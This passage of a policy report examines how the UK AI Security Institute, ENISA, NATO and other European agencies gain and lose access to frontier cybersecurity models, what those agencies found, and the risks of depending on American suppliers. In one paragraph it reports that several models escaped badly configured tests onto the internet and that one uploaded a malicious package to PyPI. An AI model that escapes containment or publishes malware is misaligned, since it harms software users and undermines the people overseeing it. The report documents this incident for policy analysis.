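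Oddly, the institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Either the order came after the Astra tests, or US officials were stricter with Anthropic, whose foreign customers they had been reviewing since the spring.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". By December the institute had deep access to OpenAI's models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security than the one Mythos Preview took over in April, and the testers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run. The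 institute expected to test other developers' models later.

The White House reportedly cut off the institute's access in September, despite closer defence ties between Britain and the United States. That same month, the two countries also announced a partnership on military AI, in which their defence ministries agreed to build AI systems together. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the partnership as partly about protecting critical infrastructure.

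### How British agencies use the models for defence

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial of frontier models on the government's own software. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the science department. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that the centre held hackathons in which teams used the models to search government code that was already public.

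The teams found 407 vulnerabilities across nine departments. Some could have let an attacker get past a login or run code on a government system. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. LeoDex's *UK Government AI Hackathons Uncover 407 Vulnerabilities for $16K* puts the token cost at £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This excludes staff time, which probably cost more.

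The trial did not include simulated attacks on networks. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) reports that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams set the model up. If that holds more widely, a government without the newest model can still do a lot of useful work.

In a two-week exercise, the institute's engineers also looked for configuration mistakes in their own cloud platform (AI Security Institute, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that models were finding flaws inside government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts (2026), *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

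By October two pilots had helped departments find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the government planned to extend the work. The figure does not show how many were serious or how many findings remain unfixed, but US agencies have published less about their own use of Mythos. Departments that search their own code can also assign staff to repair it, unlike the open-source volunteers whom Anthropic notifies of vulnerabilities.

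GCHQ plans a much larger system that would regularly scan critical British internet addresses for exposed flaws and automatically block known malicious sites. CPO Magazine reports that GCHQ accepts the government cannot build this alone. The companies it turns to may need foreign models. Some British infrastructure firms already deal with Anthropic directly. In June, the telecommunications company BT became the first of them to join Project Glasswing publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).

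### The EU's negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, said the company had also begun contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. He said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were properly defended.

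Anthropic had not yet given Mythos to any EU body. It declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission in May calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The Commission and Anthropic met in San Francisco on 29 May. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

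On 12 June the US export order barred foreigners from Mythos 5, which would have stopped ENISA from using that version. But the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June and ENISA waited until September, so the order explains only part of the delay.

A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that selected partners had received the same model three months earlier. Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1 by then, but ENISA did not yet have access to it, according to *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members to a tier that includes Mythos 5.1, so ENISA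 may since have gained access.

Glasswing members may use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because a model with strict filters could refuse the exploit work that an agency needs to measure the danger.

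The Next Web also contrasts ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos with the week or so it took to get GPT-6 Astra. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, because ENISA already had a relationship with the company by September. OpenAI also released Astra to the public, with exploit creation blocked, while Anthropic has never put Mythos on general sale. Even so, OpenAI made its first offer in May without months of public pressure.

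Both sides had reason to be careful about secure access. The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the internet from badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. An agency that tests such a model needs an isolated network as well as rules on who may log in.

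On 2 August the Commission gained the power under the EU's AI Act to demand access to models and to make companies reduce the risks of their most advanced ones. Pisonero Hernández had explained this power in June in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The Commission has not said whether it influenced Anthropic. The power is for supervising companies, so it would help ENISA examine a model but probably not use one every day to protect EU networks.

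### What European agencies have found

ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU, the institutions' incident response team, also used several companies' models to search 27 software projects for flaws. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84.

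That is close to the 94.2% that outside firms confirmed in Anthropic's open-source findings. It suggests that a careful agency can get reliable results from a mixture of models. But Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) notes that the review covered source code rather than running applications.

Poland's incident response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to look for flaws that attackers were apparently already using in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers checked the results on real devices and found six vulnerabilities. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen.

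France's cyber agency and a national agency in Germany also have access to OpenAI's models. Outside the EU, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses OpenAI's Daybreak products to defend civilian infrastructure. The announced work does not cover military systems, although Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an obvious military use for such models.

### NATO's access to OpenAI's models

In March OpenAI was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had at first said it would cover all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson said he had misspoken, Techzine reported.

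OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, announced that NATO's core institutions have access to the company's advanced cybersecurity models. They get access through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's shared IT. Staff can use the models to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes.

NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. In April the UK institute allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network, so NATO's highest monthly use would be enough for 3,000 such attempts. This suggests NATO is doing more than a small trial, but it does not show how many flaws NATO has found or fixed.

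Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said that studying its token use would help it control costs and "evaluate competing solutions". NATO therefore seems open to other suppliers. OpenAI also stressed that the work follows NATO's principle of responsible and safe AI use, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI, siber güvenlik modellerini NATO'nun erişimine sunacak*. That principle is a milder starting point than the Pentagon's "any lawful use", but because it is general, it gives a supplier less to enforce than a contract clause would.

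From 2 to 6 November, participants in the Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre of excellence organised the exercise and emphasised human oversight. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped the participants. Cyber operations can include attacks, which OpenAI's terms allow on an exercise network but do not clearly allow on an adversary's network.

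An official told Konkel and DiMolfetta (2026) that NATO's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold as AI threats have grown (*NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*). The increase covers cyber defence as a whole, so it gives little indication of how much NATO spends on frontier models. The article also reports that attackers used AI in recent breaches of American and Canadian systems.

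### Who sees the queries and who can end access

| | UK AI Security Institute | ENISA | NATO's core institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Testing models | Testing models and finding flaws | Protecting allied networks |
| Models | OpenAI's GPT-6 models, with others expected | Mythos 5 and OpenAI's models | OpenAI's cybersecurity models |
| Permitted work | Evaluation, including with safeguards off | Defence only, for Mythos | Authorised security work |
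| Delay or interruption | Newest models reportedly withheld in September | Five months for Mythos | Talks by March, access announced in November |

In each case the company decides whether to admit the organisation. For Anthropic's models, the US government also influences the decision, partly because it fears that a foreign partner could let a model leak. That fear is reasonable, but the companies' own security may be just as weak. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

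The companies normally run Mythos and Daybreak on their own computers or those of American cloud providers. The exact arrangements for ENISA and NATO are not public, but a foreign agency's queries probably pass through American-run systems. Those queries can include the agency's private source code, and the answers can reveal unpatched vulnerabilities in its networks. US law can compel American companies to hand over data they hold, and the NSA looks for flaws in foreign networks. An ally may therefore want to keep this information in its own country, even if it doesn't expect hostility from the US.

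The risk depends on which code the agency searches. The British hackathons used public code, so the queries revealed little, although the unpatched flaws they found were sensitive. Searching a defence ministry's private code would reveal much more. An agency doing so would want to run the model on machines it controls, or at least have a contract that limits what the company stores and who can read it.

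Either the company or the US government can end access. An agency can partly protect itself against the company doing so by negotiating a notice period or keeping a second supplier ready. Neither step helps much against the US government, since the June order took effect on the day it arrived and the second supplier is usually American too. If the Telegraph's account is right, an instruction to the companies was enough in September.

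The AI Act doesn't solve this problem either. If the European Commission demanded access to a model and the US government forbade the company to give it, the company would have to disobey one of them. It would probably obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives and stop its exports.

### The alternatives to depending on an American company

The quickest option is an agreement with Washington. It gives a government the best models, but only while the agreement holds. Britain got its access back within weeks, probably because the institute's tests are useful to the companies and to US officials. A smaller country has less to offer. Six countries and ten companies, but not the United States, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, The Next Web reported that month. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents.

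A government that uses an open-weight model does not depend on a supplier's permission. It can download the model, run it on its own machines and keep its queries private, and nobody can switch it off. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was the best open-weight model for cyber work at the time of testing. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

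OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public in July, never managed to take over the Zero Energy network. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in every completed run. A government that relied on a model several months old could therefore badly underestimate what a well-equipped attacker can do.

The gap probably matters less for ordinary defence. Older models can find many flaws in government code, and the British trial suggests that a team can gain more from a good set-up than from a better model. The larger drawback is that criminals can download an open-weight model on the same day as the government. Vetted access to Mythos is supposed to give defenders a head start, which a government using only open models doesn't get.

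An agency may also hesitate to use a Chinese model to search its most sensitive code. Running the model offline would keep the code private but would not rule out tampering, so the agency would want to compare the model's findings with those of another model, as ENISA and CERT-EU could in their review.

A domestic model would give a government the most control but would probably be the least capable option. In March, Techzine called the French company Mistral the only real European provider and judged that its models did not match Claude, Gemini or GPT on any benchmark. The bank BNP Paribas has nevertheless expanded its work with Mistral to prepare for powerful cyber models. Governments could likewise use a domestic model for code that they will not send to an American company, and stronger foreign models for everything else.

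Building a competitive model would also take years and a great deal of computing power. It would not end disputes over permitted uses, since the Pentagon had such a dispute with an American company. But a European government could settle a dispute with a European supplier in its own courts, without waiting for a decision in Washington.
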